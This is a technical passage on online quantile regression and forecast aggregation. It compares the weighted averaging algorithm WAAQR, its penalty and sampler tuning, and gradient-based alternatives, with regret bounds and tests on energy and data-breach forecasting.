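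| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Refitting without a penalty | 1 |
| Refitting with the penalty a√t‖θ‖₁ | 0 |
| WAAQR | 0.28 |

Refitting with the penalty would be simpler than averaging, but it has no comparable guarantee. In this game, an opponent can choose 1 whenever the penalised forecast is 0, and −1 whenever it is 1. Once the 1s outnumber the −1s by just enough to overcome the penalty, which happens soon, the forecast is 0 in about half the rounds and 1 in the others. The learner loses 0.75 per round on average, compared with 0.5 for the constant forecast 0, so its regret is about T/4 (author's construction). This is half the regret of plain refitting, but it still grows in proportion to T.

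The highest-weight formula is better for finding a few relevant signals among many. *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) notes that the fully Bayesian lasso doesn't select variables, and *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) calls the full posterior "a useless object" in this setting.

*Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) measures the difference in a problem where n unknown means, all in fact zero, are estimated from one noisy observation each. With penalty constant λ, the full posterior has a total squared error of order at least n/λ², while the best possible order is ln n. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regression* (2023) gives √(2 ln n) as the order of λ that suits the lasso. For 1,000 means, n/λ² is then about 72 and ln n is about 7 (author's calculation, ignoring constants).

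WAAQR's regret bound also improves little when the competitor is sparse. A competitor with many zero coefficients has a smaller ‖θ‖₁, but the logarithmic term still grows with the total number of coefficients, n. Other priors give better bounds for sparse competitors. For example, the prior behind the exponentiated gradient method gives a bound that depends on n only through a logarithm.

### Choosing the penalty constant

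The constant a appears in two terms of the regret bound, √T a‖θ‖₁ and √T n ln(1 + √T X/a). Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

a(a + √T X) = n√T X/‖θ‖₁.

When √T X is much larger than n/‖θ‖₁, the solution is close to a = n/‖θ‖₁, one over the average size of the coefficients. The bound is then approximately

√T (n + n ln(1 + √T X‖θ‖₁/n) + (B − A)²),

which is of order n√T ln T. The same choice of a works for any learning-rate constant c (author's derivation).

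The next table gives the bound for two coefficients after 10,000 rounds, with X = 1 and B − A = 1 (author's calculation).

| a | Bound if ‖θ‖₁ = 1 | Bound if ‖θ‖₁ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,805 | 1,823 |
| 0.2 | 1,363 | 1,543 |
| 2 | 1,086 | 2,886 |
| 20 | 2,458 | 20,458 |
| 200 | 20,181 | 200,181 |

Setting the parameter a too low is much safer than setting it too high. If a is k times its best value, the bound rises by about n√T(k − 1 − ln k). For two coefficients and 10,000 rounds, this is about 280 if a is ten times too low and about 1,340 if it is ten times too high.

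The learner can't optimise a in advance, mainly because the best value depends on ‖θ‖₁, the size of the best formula's coefficients, which becomes clear only after the outcomes have arrived. Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan instead give the reason that T, the number of rounds, is usually unknown, but T has little effect. With two coefficients and ‖θ‖₁ = 1, the best a is 1.7 for 100 rounds and 2.0 for a million.

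Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan chose a from past data. They tried four values between 0.1 and 1 on a year of Austrian wind power data. At their best sampler setting, a = 0.1 gave the lowest total loss, 28.8, compared with 116.9 for a = 1. This fits the formula, since power output in the hundreds probably requires large coefficients. But the sampler's step size affected the loss far more than a did, so part of the difference may come from how well the sampler approximated the integral.

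A learner without past data can use several values of a at once by taking as its prior a weighted average of K Laplace priors, where the kth has constant a_k and weight w_k. The integral in the proof is then at least w_k times its value under the kth prior alone, so the bound for every a_k holds with an extra term of √T ln(1/w_k) (author's derivation). With equal weights on the five values in the table, the extra term is 161. This guarantees a regret of at most 1,247 if ‖θ‖₁ = 1 and 1,704 if ‖θ‖₁ = 10, and the learner doesn't need to know which is the case.

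This doesn't work for c, because c isn't part of the prior. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, solve the problem more generally by running K complete learners with different learning rates and priors, and treating them as experts in a second mixture. The second mixture adds regret of order √(T ln K) if it scores each learner by its average loss.

### Gaussian and Laplace priors

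For squared error, Vovk used a Gaussian prior in the method now known as the Aggregating Algorithm for Regression. A Gaussian prior penalises the sum of squared coefficients, written ‖θ‖₂². If outcomes lie in [−Y, Y], the algorithm guarantees

R_T(θ) ≤ a‖θ‖₂² + nY² ln(1 + TX²/a).

This bound grows like n ln T, and Vovk proved that no algorithm can improve the factor n. With two coefficients, a = X = Y = 1 and θ = (1, 0), it is about 19 after 10,000 rounds. WAAQR's bound for the pinball loss on the same interval is 1,423 (author's calculation).

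The difference comes from the loss rather than the prior. Under the pinball loss, the main terms of the WAA's regret bound are √T(‖θ‖₂²/(2s²) + (n/2) ln T) with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s and √T(a‖θ‖₁ + (n/2) ln T) with the Laplace prior, so both bounds grow at the same rate in T (author's derivation).

The Laplace prior is safer than the Gaussian when the learner has little idea of the right scale for the coefficients, because it penalizes coefficients much larger than expected less heavily. If a learner sets each prior for coefficients of a certain size and the best formula's coefficients turn out to be ten times as large, the penalty term in the brackets rises from n to 10n with the Laplace prior and from n/2 to 50n with the Gaussian (author's calculation).

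With squared error, the Gaussian prior also makes the computation easy, because the weights stay Gaussian and their average has an exact formula that takes about n² operations per round. It is almost the same as ridge regression's formula, but it includes the current signal before forecasting, which protects it in Vovk's example with a fast-growing signal. Under the pinball loss, a Gaussian prior doesn't give Gaussian weights, so it loses this advantage.

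### When the signals are forecasts

The signal x_t can be a list of forecasts from n models, in which case the coefficients θ are combination weights. WAAQR then competes with every fixed weighting of the models, including those that give one model a weight of 1 and the others 0. The WAA for a finite pool competes only with the individual models.

The larger pool has a larger bound. For three models, outcomes between 0 and 1, q = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, WAAQR's bound with a = 1 is 1,585 against any weighting with ‖θ‖₁ = 1. The WAA's bound with c = 1 is 191 against the best model (author's calculation). WAAQR is therefore worth considering mainly when some combination is much better than the best single model, for example because the models' errors offset each other.

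Combination weights are often required to be non-negative and to sum to one. An L1 penalty then has no effect, because ‖θ‖₁ = 1 for every permitted weighting. If the weights must sum to one but can be negative, ‖θ‖₁ is 1 plus twice the total absolute value of the negative weights, so the penalty penalizes only negative weights. If the weights are unconstrained, the penalty also shrinks their sum towards zero, which makes the combined forecast too small when all the models forecast large positive numbers.

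A learner who wants non-negative weights that sum to one can do without a. Give all such weightings equal prior density, and suppose that the models' forecasts lie in [A, B]. The regret with c = 1 is then at most

√T (((n − 1)/2) ln T + (B − A) + (B − A)²).

In the three-model example, this is 1,121 (author's derivation).

Free weights are useful when the models share a bias, but they can be unstable. If two models make almost the same forecasts, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give nearly the same result as weights of 5 and −4, so small changes in the data can change the fitted weights a lot. The L1 norm is 1 for the first pair and 9 for the second, so the penalty strongly favours the first. *Combining Value-at-Risk forecasts using penalized quantile regressions* (Bayer, 2018) uses penalties for this reason when combining risk forecasts for the stocks in the Dow Jones index.

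Equal weights are a more natural starting point than zero. Let θ_c be the list with every entry equal to 1/n, and use the prior density (a/2)^n exp(−a‖θ − θ_c‖₁). The theorem still holds, with ‖θ − θ_c‖₁ in place of ‖θ‖₁. Only one step of the proof changes, where the triangle inequality becomes

a‖θ − θ_c‖₁ ≤ a‖θ₀ − θ_c‖₁ + a‖θ − θ₀‖₁.

The remaining steps never use the prior's centre (author's derivation).

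The penalty term in the bound is now zero against the equal-weight average. Against a single model, it rises from a to 2a(1 − 1/n), which is 1.8a for ten models. The logarithmic term doesn't change, so the bound stays about as large as before. The forecasts change more, especially early on, because the learner starts near the equal-weight average instead of near zero. A large value of a keeps it there for longer, which is now less risky if the equal-weight average is a good forecast.

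In simulations and on real data, De Gooijer (2023) found that a hybrid method based on penalised quantile averaging gave more accurate quantile forecasts than the non-hybrid methods. The improvement was most prominent against a simple equal-weight combination.

### Lasso-penalised averaging of electricity price forecasts

Uniejewski and Weron (2019), in *Regularized Quantile Regression Averaging for probabilistic electricity price forecasting*, apply the penalised regression directly in a method called LASSO QRA. It extends quantile regression averaging (QRA), which fits a quantile regression with the point forecasts of several models as its signals. The two best teams in the price track of a 2014 energy forecasting competition used variants of QRA, but later work found that it did badly when given more than a few inputs of uneven quality. LASSO QRA adds the penalty λ‖θ‖₁ so that it can drop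 the less useful inputs.

*Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies* (Uniejewski, 2023), a thesis that includes the published version, gives the full results. The inputs were 25 forecasts from one price model, fitted to 56 to 728 days of past data. Each day, the method refitted its weights on the previous 364 days, separately for each hour and each of 99 quantile levels. The tests covered 825 days in Poland and 1,464 days in the Nordic market.

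| Market | Average pinball loss, LASSO QRA | Best benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 6.05 | 6.18 |
| Nordic | 0.71 | 0.73 |

These are improvements of 2–3%. The figures for LASSO QRA use the value of λ that performed best on the test data, which favours the method. But two automatic rules that chose λ from past data did about as well, and both were significantly better than the benchmarks.

The thesis also simulates a company that uses the Polish forecasts to trade electricity with a battery. The company earned the most, 45,396 złoty, using LASSO QRA with an automatically chosen λ. It earned 44,088 złoty using the best benchmark and 37,722 using point forecasts.

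Free weights matter in this application because the inputs are forecasts of the average price, and non-negative weights that sum to one could never produce a 0.95-quantile above the highest input. Free weights can sum to more than one for high quantiles and less than one for low ones.

LASSO QRA is the batch counterpart of WAAQR's highest-weight formula. One of its best settings, λ = 77 on 364 days, matches the penalty a√t when a is about 4 (author's calculation). LASSO QRA has no regret guarantee because it keeps only the best-fitting weights and refits them every day. WAAQR's guarantee would be of no practical use here either. With 25 signals, 825 rounds for each hour, and outcomes and signals scaled between 0 and 1, WAAQR's regret bound for ‖θ‖₁ = 1 is about 1.5 per round even with the best a, while no single loss can exceed 1 (author's calculation).

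## Computing the mixture, and cheaper algorithms

WAAQR's forecast is an average over infinitely many formulas. A grid with 100 values per coefficient would approximate it well enough for one or two coefficients, but would need a million points for three and ten billion for five. Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan instead estimate the average from random samples of θ. This is slow, and they don't prove how accurate the estimate is. Other algorithms avoid sampling by keeping a single list of coefficients, and several also have smaller regret bounds.

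### The sampler

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method, takes a random walk through the possible coefficients. In WAAQR, round t runs as follows:

1. Start from the last θ of the previous round, or from zero in the first round.
2. Propose a new θ by adding a normal random number with standard deviation σ to each coefficient.
3. Divide the weight of the proposed θ by the weight of the current one. If the ratio is at least 1, move. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
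4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been M proposals, recording the position after each.
5. Discard the first M₀ positions, called the burn-in, and average the clipped forecasts of the rest.

In the earlier example with one coefficient, a = 1 and a first outcome of 0.7, the weight at θ = 0.9 is 0.75 times the weight at θ = 0.5. The walk therefore accepts a proposed move from 0.5 to 0.9 with probability 0.75 and always accepts the reverse move. Once it visits 0.9 three-quarters as often as 0.5, it makes the two moves equally often, so these frequencies persist. In the long run, the walk visits every region in proportion to its weight. It uses only ratios of weights, so the integral that normalises them cancels and need not be computed.

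Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan used M = 1,500, M₀ = 300, a = 0.1 and σ = 3 in their wind power test. Their pseudo-code averages all M positions, and the burn-in appears only in the text.

### What the tuning table shows

They chose σ and a by running WAAQR on a year of past data at the median:

| Step size σ | Proposals accepted, a = 0.1 | Loss, a = 0.1 | Loss, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 1,821.8 | 1,810.4 |
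| 1.0 | 0.550 | 823.5 | 877.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.482 | 216.3 | 379.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.375 | 28.8 | 116.9 |

WAAQR's forecast is defined without the step size, so with exact integrals every row would show the same loss for a given a. The 63-fold difference between the first and last rows at a = 0.1 therefore comes from the sampler. The table's unit is unclear, so its losses can safely be compared only with each other. Even if they are in thousands, a loss of 28.8 over a year of hourly data is about 3 an hour, compared with roughly 140 an hour in the later test (author's calculation).

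The likely cause is slow mixing, meaning that the starting point affects the walk's position for a long time. The walk starts at zero, and good coefficients may be far from there because power output is in the hundreds. Where the weight rises steeply, the walk accepts the half of its proposals that go uphill and rejects nearly all the others, which would produce an acceptance rate just above one half. Each proposal then moves the walk uphill by about 0.4σ on average, or 300 units in 1,500 proposals for σ = 0.5 and 1,800 units for σ = 3 (author's calculation). Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan's graphs fit this explanation. With σ = 3, the walk reaches the highest weights after around 800 proposals, but with σ = 0.5 it is still climbing after 1,500.

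The choice of σ matters much less in the tuning table in *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression*. At a = 0.1, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the acceptance rate from 0.69 to 0.22, but the loss only falls from 281.7 to 268.0. Raising a from 0.1 to 1 roughly halves the loss. The outcomes are logarithms of modest size, so good coefficients are probably close to the starting point. Rescaling the wind data before running WAAQR would probably have made σ less critical there too.

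### The cost of re-scoring the past

With a finite pool, the learner keeps a running total of each expert's loss. The sampler can't do this, because almost every proposal is a formula that it has never scored. It must compute the proposed formula's loss on all t − 1 past rounds, at a cost of about n multiplications per round. With M proposals in each of T rounds, the total is about

M n T²/2.

For M = 1,500 and T = 5,000, this is 18.75 billion multiplications per coefficient. The wind model has three coefficients (an intercept, wind speed and temperature), so the total is about 56 billion, which takes roughly a minute on a computer that does a billion per second. A million rounds would take about 26 days (author's calculation). The learner must also store every past signal and outcome, and run a separate walk for each quantile level.

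### Sampling error and the guarantee

The regret theorem covers only the exact integral. Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan cite general results showing that the walk converges, but they say the speed of convergence is harder to estimate and do not prove a rate.

Random noise in the samples doesn't weaken the bound on expected regret if the outcomes don't react to the forecasts and every recorded θ has exactly the distribution given by the weights (author's derivation). With one sample per round, the learner copies a randomly drawn expert, and its expected regret satisfies the same bound, as in a finite pool. Averaging several samples can't raise the expected loss, because the pinball loss is convex.

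A walk that hasn't converged can increase the expected loss. If its probability of being in any region is wrong by at most δ_t, the increase is at most Lδ_t, where L is the largest possible loss. If δ_t is at most 1/√t, this adds at most 2L√T to the regret, which doesn't change its order. There is no proof that 1,500 proposals make the error this small.

Starting each round from the previous round's last sample helps because the weights change slowly. From one round to the next, the normalised weight of any θ changes by a factor of at most exp(1.5L/√t). For L = 0.9 and t = 10,000, the change is less than 1.4%. For wind power in its original unit, L is at least 140, and the weights can still change by a factor of about 20 after 5,000 rounds (author's calculation). Setting c to suit the unit of the data therefore makes sampling easier and tightens the regret bound.

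### Clipping creates valleys

A weight function is log-concave if its logarithm is concave. Such a function has no separate peaks with valleys between them, so a walk can reach the highest weights from anywhere without going downhill. Mathematicians have known since the early 1990s that suitable random walks can sample from log-concave densities in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. The proofs assume particular walks and starting conditions, and their constants are far too large to justify a choice like M = 1,500. There is no such general result for densities with several peaks, where crossing a valley can take time exponential in its depth.

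Without clipping, WAAQR's weights are log-concave. The negative log of the weight is, up to a constant, L_{t−1}(θ)/√t + a‖θ‖₁, and both terms are convex because the pinball loss is convex and the forecast x′θ is linear in θ. With clipping, the loss is flat once x′θ leaves [A, B], and a function that is flat on both sides of a dip isn't convex.

For example (author's construction), let q = 0.5 and a = 0.1, with one coefficient, an outcome interval of [0, 1], and outcomes that are always 0.5. The signal alternates between 1 and 0.1. After 20,000 rounds, the clipped weights have one peak at θ = 0.5, which gives the correct forecast when the signal is 1, and another at θ = 5, which gives the correct forecast when the signal is 0.1. Each peak holds about half the total weight. Between them, at θ = 1, the weight is millions of times lower than at θ = 0.5. A walk with σ = 0.5 and 1,500 proposals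 per round would stay near one peak for hundreds of rounds at a time. When the signal is 1, the exact forecast is 0.76, but the walk would forecast about 0.5 or 1, depending on which peak it was near. Without clipping, the weights have only the peak at θ = 0.5.

WAAQR, as published, clips, so the theorem applies to its exact forecast, but its weights may have valleys. The published pseudo-code for CQAR, the time-series version, doesn't clip. This makes its weights easier to sample from, but the theorem doesn't cover its forecasts.

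*Adaptive and optimal online linear regression on ℓ1-balls* (Gerchinovitz and Yu, 2011) gives a way to avoid clipping under squared error. It keeps the loss unchanged for forecasts within a range and continues it as a straight line outside, which limits its slope and keeps it convex. The change doesn't help with the pinball loss, which is already straight outside [A, B].

A learner can keep the weights log-concave and still have a guarantee by limiting the coefficients to ‖θ‖₁ ≤ U (author's derivation). All forecasts then lie between −UX and UX, where X is the largest absolute value of any signal entry, so the losses are bounded without clipping. This region of coefficients is convex, so setting the weight to zero outside it keeps the weight log-concave. But the learner must know U and X, and the forecast range in the regret bound becomes 2UX, which may be much larger than B − A.

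### Replacing losses by gradients

The re-scoring can be avoided altogether if the learner replaces each round's loss by a straight-line approximation. Let θ_t be the learner's coefficients in round t, and define the gradient as

g_t = −q x_t if y_t > x_t′θ_t, and (1 − q)x_t if y_t < x_t′θ_t.

If the forecast is exactly right, either value will do. Because the pinball loss is convex, every θ satisfies

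λ(y_t, x_t′θ_t) − λ(y_t, x_t′θ) ≤ g_t′(θ_t − θ).

Summing over rounds shows that the regret is at most the regret for the linear losses g_t′θ. *Online Learning* uses this step to turn any algorithm for linear losses into one for convex losses. The only information about the past needed to compute the total linear loss of any θ is the sum of the gradients, a list of n numbers.

The same replacement, known as the gradient trick, strengthens the WAA for a finite pool. Each expert receives the score s_tγ_t(i) instead of its actual loss, where s_t is −q if the outcome was above the learner's forecast and 1 − q if it was below. The score of a weighted average of experts is the weighted average of their scores, so no fixed average can have a lower total score than the best single expert. Low regret in score against every expert therefore means low regret in pinball loss against every fixed average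 of the experts.

This leaves the bound at L√(T ln N). For three models, q = 0.9, outcomes between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 94 against every non-negative weighting that sums to one. Spreading prior weight evenly over these weightings gave a bound of 1,121 (author's calculation).

Suppose q = 0.5, the outcome is always 0.5, and one expert always forecasts 0.2 and the other 0.6 (author's construction). The ordinary WAA moves all its weight to the expert at 0.6 over time, so its average loss approaches 0.05. In the gradient version, the expert at 0.6 gains weight whenever the learner's forecast is too low, and the expert at 0.2 gains weight whenever it is too high. The weights settle near 0.25 for the expert at 0.2 and 0.75 for the expert at 0.6, so the forecast approaches 0.5 and the average loss goes to zero.

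### Online gradient descent

The simplest algorithm for linear losses starts at θ₁ = 0 and moves against the gradient with a fixed learning rate η:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηg_t.

When q = 0.9, η = 0.1 and the signal is (1, 0.5), an outcome above the forecast raises the two coefficients by 0.09 and 0.045, and an outcome below it lowers them by 0.01 and 0.005.

The proof tracks the distance to an arbitrary competitor θ. Expanding the square gives

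‖θ_{t+1} − θ‖₂² = ‖θ_t − θ‖₂² − 2ηg_t′(θ_t − θ) + η²‖g_t‖₂².

Solving for g_t′(θ_t − θ) and summing over rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and last. The result is

R_T(θ) ≤ ‖θ‖₂²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ‖g_t‖₂².

No gradient is longer than G = max(q, 1 − q)X√n. With η = ‖θ‖₂/(G√T), the bound becomes ‖θ‖₂G√T. For two coefficients, ‖θ‖₂ = 1, X = 1, q = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 127, while WAAQR's is 1,123, or about 340 with the best c. The gradient-based bound falls below the limit for a constant forecast after about 200 rounds (author's calculation). The learner can clip its forecast to [A, B] without ever increasing its loss.

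The weakness is that the choice of η depends on T and on the size of the best coefficients. *Online Learning* warns that gradient descent with a learning rate that changes over time can fail if nothing limits the coefficients. As with the WAA, the remedy is to apply the current rate to the whole sum of past gradients.

Gradient descent is a form of exponential weights. *Online Learning* shows that, with a Gaussian prior and linear losses, the weights remain Gaussian and their mean follows the gradient descent update. Under a Laplace prior, the mean also has a formula, but only while the learning rate times each entry of the summed gradients stays between −a and a. Outside that range, the linear loss outweighs the prior's penalty and the integral is infinite (author's derivation).

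### Exponentiated gradient on an L1 ball

The factor √n in G makes gradient descent's bound poor when there are many signals. The exponentiated gradient method, which Kivinen and Warmuth introduced in 1997, replaces √n with a logarithmic factor. Gerchinovitz and Yu use a version that competes with all formulas satisfying ‖θ‖₁ ≤ U. This region, an L1 ball, has 2n corners, where one coefficient is U or −U and the others are zero. Every formula in the region is a weighted average of the corners, so the gradient trick reduces the problem to a pool of 2n experts.

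For each coefficient j, the algorithm keeps two weights:

p_j⁺ ∝ exp(−ηU Σg_{s,j}) and p_j⁻ ∝ exp(ηU Σg_{s,j}).

The sums run over past rounds, and all 2n weights together add up to 1. The coefficient is then θ_j = U(p_j⁺ − p_j⁻).

Gerchinovitz and Yu set the rate from the gradients seen so far, so the learner needs to know only U. Their result also holds for losses with corners, such as the pinball loss. With Γ as the largest absolute value of any gradient entry, it gives

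R_T(θ) ≤ 4UΓ(√(T ln(2n)) + 2 ln(2n) + 3).

If the learner also knows X, the WAA's falling rate improves this bound to 2 max(q, 1 − q)UX√(T ln(2n)). In the example with two coefficients and U = 1, the improved bound is 212, somewhat worse than gradient descent's. With 1,000 coefficients, it is 496, while gradient descent's is 2,846 (author's calculation).

This comparison assumes that one coefficient is 1 and the rest are zero. If the best formula instead has 1,000 coefficients of 0.001 each, ‖θ‖₂ is only 0.032, and gradient descent with the right η has a bound of 90. Gradient descent therefore suits problems with many small coefficients, while exponentiated gradient suits those with a few large ones.

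### Algorithms that need no tuning to the coefficients

Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, remove the need to know the size of θ by treating the learner as a gambler. The gambler starts with wealth ε and bets a fraction of it in every round, and the gradients play the part of the coin. After the learner has rescaled the gradients so that none is longer than 1, its coefficients are

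θ_t = −(1/t)(Σg_s)(ε − Σg_s′θ_s),

with both sums over past rounds. The last bracket is the current wealth. If the gradients keep pointing the same way, the gambler bets almost everything on their continuing to do so, and the wealth nearly doubles each round.

Suppose there is one coefficient, the signal is always 1 and the outcome is always 1,000. With ε = 1, the betting algorithm's forecast passes 1,000 in round 14. Setting η = 1/√T for T = 10,000 rounds gives gradient descent a step size of 0.01. Its forecast then moves by 0.01 per round and would need 100,000 rounds to reach 1,000 (author's calculation).

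For rescaled gradients, Orabona and Pál's bound is of order ‖θ‖₂√(T ln(1 + ‖θ‖₂T)) for every θ and T. In the two-coefficient example it is roughly 500, about four times what gradient descent guarantees with the ideal η (author's calculation). *Online Learning* notes that no algorithm can match the ideally tuned rate without knowing the competitor, so a somewhat larger bound is unavoidable. The betting method still requires a limit on the length of the gradients, and therefore on the signals.

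### Sparse online aggregation

If only a few of many signals matter, the regret should depend mainly on s, the number of nonzero coefficients in the best formula. Gaillard and Wintenberger show that exponential weights on a fine grid can nearly achieve this for suitably curved losses, but the grid needs about Tⁿ points. Their efficient algorithms use the 2n corners of the L1 ball plus a few promising formulas, and they restart after 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds with newly chosen formulas.

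BOA+, an algorithm for arbitrary data, adds versions of the best formula so far that keep only some of its coefficients. Its total regret is of order √(sn) ln n, apart from logarithms of T, if every round's loss is strongly convex, meaning curved at least as much as some fixed parabola. The pinball loss isn't strongly convex, so on arbitrary sequences only the usual √(T ln n) bound holds.

SABOA, their algorithm for independent random data, adds shortened versions of its own average coefficients from the previous block. Only the expected loss has to be curved. In the strongest case, the expected loss of any θ exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times the squared distance to a best formula. SABOA's total excess in expected loss is then of order s² ln n, apart from a term in ln ln T. For quantiles, this condition holds if the true quantile is one of the linear formulas, the density of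 the outcomes is bounded below across the range of the forecasts, and no signal is a linear combination of the others (author's application).

### The methods compared

The numbers in the table are for T = 10,000, q = 0.9, outcomes between 0 and 1, X = 1, and a best formula with one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. WAAQR uses a = c = 1 (author's calculation).

| Method | Regret, up to constants | Bound for n = 2 | Bound for n = 1,000 | Work in round t | Needs to know |
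|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAAQR | √T(a‖θ‖₁ + n ln(1 + √T X/a)) | 1,123 | 462,000 | Mnt, without a proven accuracy | A, B |
| Gradient descent | ‖θ‖₂X√(nT) | 127 | 2,846 | n | T, X, ‖θ‖₂ |
| Exponentiated gradient | UX√(T ln n) | 212 | 496 | n | X, U ≥ ‖θ‖₁ |
| Coin betting | ‖θ‖₂X√(nT ln(1 + ‖θ‖₂T)) | about 500 | about 11,000 | n | X |
| SABOA, independent random data only | s² ln n | – | – | about n | X, U ≥ ‖θ‖₁ |

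A constant forecast has a regret of at most 900 here, so with 1,000 signals only exponentiated gradient has a useful guarantee. Choosing the best c would lower WAAQR's bound to about 8,900, which is still well above 900.

WAAQR's bound is smaller than gradient descent's when signals can be very large, because clipping keeps X inside a logarithm. With two coefficients, X = 1,000 and a million rounds, WAAQR's bound is about 30,000, well below the constant forecast's limit of 90,000. Gradient descent's bound is about 1.3 million (author's calculation).

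## How the method performed on real data

On real data, the WAA's regret has been far below its worst-case bound, and its forecasts have usually been slightly better than a plain average of the same models. The evidence for WAAQR is weaker, because its tests compared it with a formula fitted to older data rather than the best formula in hindsight.

### Wind and solar power in Austria

Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan forecast Austria's hourly wind and solar power from weather data. They trained three models on 2015 and tested them on January to July 2016, about 5,100 hours. One was a linear quantile regression. The others were a quantile random forest, which combines many decision trees grown separately, and gradient-boosted trees, which are grown one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The signals were wind speed and temperature for wind power, and direct and diffuse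 radiation for solar power. The WAA started with equal weights on the three models. The total pinball losses, in thousands, were:

| Source and level | Random forest | Boosted trees | Quantile regression | Plain average | WAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 0.25 | 538.5 | 491.2 | 516.6 | 500.3 | 493.0 |
| Wind, 0.5 | 757.0 | 707.5 | 730.7 | 714.0 | 709.0 |
| Wind, 0.75 | 668.3 | 610.7 | 633.9 | 616.6 | 610.1 |
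| Wind, 0.95 | 270.5 | 222.1 | 217.5 | 216.0 | 211.0 |
| Solar, 0.25 | 48.6 | 98.3 | 53.1 | 63.8 | 50.1 |
| Solar, 0.5 | 70.5 | 110.7 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 69.2 |
| Solar, 0.75 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| Solar, 0.95 | 29.2 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 20.8 |

The WAA had a lower loss than the plain average in all eight cases. It also beat the best single model in four, at levels 0.75 and 0.95 for both sources. In the other four, its loss was 0.2% to 3.1% higher than the best model's.

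The WAA beat the plain average by a large margin only where one model performed badly. For solar power at the two lower quantile levels, the boosted trees' loss was 60–100% higher than the best model's, and the WAA's loss was 21% and 13% lower than the plain average's. In the other six cases, the WAA's loss was between 0.7% and 2.3% lower than the plain average's.

This pattern follows from the totals, which determine the final weights when c = 0.01 (author's calculation). For solar power at 0.25, the boosted trees ended with less than 0.1% of the weight. At 0.95, where the three models' totals were closer, the final weights were about 0.48, 0.32 and 0.21, so the WAA's forecast was close to the plain average.

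Most of the WAA's advantage over the best single model came from bracketing, since the plain average also beat that model in three of the four cases. In the fourth case, wind power at the 0.75 quantile, the WAA beat the best single model by only 0.1%.

The regret was far below the bound. At the median for wind power, the WAA lost 1,500 more than the boosted trees. With outcomes from 0 to roughly 1,500, c = 0.01 and three models, the version of the bound based on Hoeffding's lemma allows a regret of about 108,000, or 15% of the boosted trees' loss (author's calculation). This worst-case bound is smallest at c = 0.0028, so Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan's learner reacted to past losses more than three times as strongly as it would have at that value. It still did well, as one would expect when outcomes depend on the weather rather than on an adversary trying to mislead the learner.

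These results cover seven months in one country, and Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan report no significance tests. Forecast errors in neighbouring hours are usually similar, so 5,100 hours contain much less information than 5,100 independent rounds. Differences of 1% could be due to chance, although the WAA beat the plain average every time.

### WAAQR against a fixed formula

Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan tested WAAQR on wind power only, at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They compared it with the linear quantile regression they had fitted to the 2015 data. WAAQR started with all coefficients at zero and learned them as the 2016 data arrived.

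At the 0.25 quantile, WAAQR was ahead for about the first 1,000 hours, then did worse and finished almost level. At 0.5 and 0.75, it was ahead most of the time. The results appear only as graphs. Judging from their scales, WAAQR's advantage was never more than about 1.4% of the rival's total loss at 0.5 and 3% at 0.75 (author's estimate). The two methods' forecasts were very different over the first 100 hours and nearly the same over the last 100.

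The theorem applies to a stronger benchmark, the θ that in hindsight fits the 2016 outcomes best. Suppose its loss at the median were 5% lower than that of the 2015 formula. A learner that beat the 2015 formula by 1% would then still have a regret of about 29,000 against the best θ (author's calculation). One ordinary quantile regression on the test data would have given the true figure, but Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan don't report one. A formula refitted every day on all past data would also have been a fairer benchmark than the fixed formula, which couldn't learn from 2016 as WAAQR could.

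WAAQR also relied on earlier data, since it used the penalty constant and step size that had worked best on the 2015 data. Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan warn that it may perform much worse with suboptimal settings.

The theorem doesn't explain the good result, because its bound with c = 1 is useless for data in this unit. With outcomes from 0 to roughly 1,500, the term √T(B − A)² alone allows a regret of about 31,500 per hour, although no single loss at the median can exceed 750. A constant forecast can keep regret to 375 per hour or less, and the term would take 36 million hours, or about 4,100 years, to fall to that level (author's calculation).

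A change of units would have made the guarantee meaningful. If the outcomes and signals are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the best formula has ‖θ‖₁ = 1, then with a = 3 and c = 16 the improved bound is 0.03 per hour, or about 46 in the original unit (author's calculation). This is a third of the average loss of roughly 140, so it rules out very bad forecasts. It is still far too loose to predict which of two good methods will perform better, since WAAQR and the 2015 formula differed by only one or two units per hour at the median.

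### Times between data breaches

*Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* tests CQAR, the time-series version of WAAQR, on 1,602 hacking breaches reported in the United States between 2005 and 2019. The outcome is the logarithm of the time between one breach and the next, and the signal is the previous five outcomes. The paper compares CQAR with a quantile autoregression (QAR) that uses the same signal and is fitted once on the first 60% of the data. Both methods forecast the last 636 cases. CQAR learned its coefficients from the test data alone, but its penalty constant and step size came from the training data.

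The comparison uses coverage instead of loss. A violation is an outcome above the forecast quantile, so at level 0.9 about 10% of outcomes should be violations. Kupiec's test checks whether the number of violations is consistent with the expected rate. Christoffersen's conditional coverage test also checks whether a violation in one round changes the probability of a violation in the next. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a failure.

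| Level | Violations expected | QAR violations | CQAR violations | QAR, conditional coverage p-value | CQAR, conditional coverage p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 63.6 | 56 | 69 | 0.354 | 0.079 |
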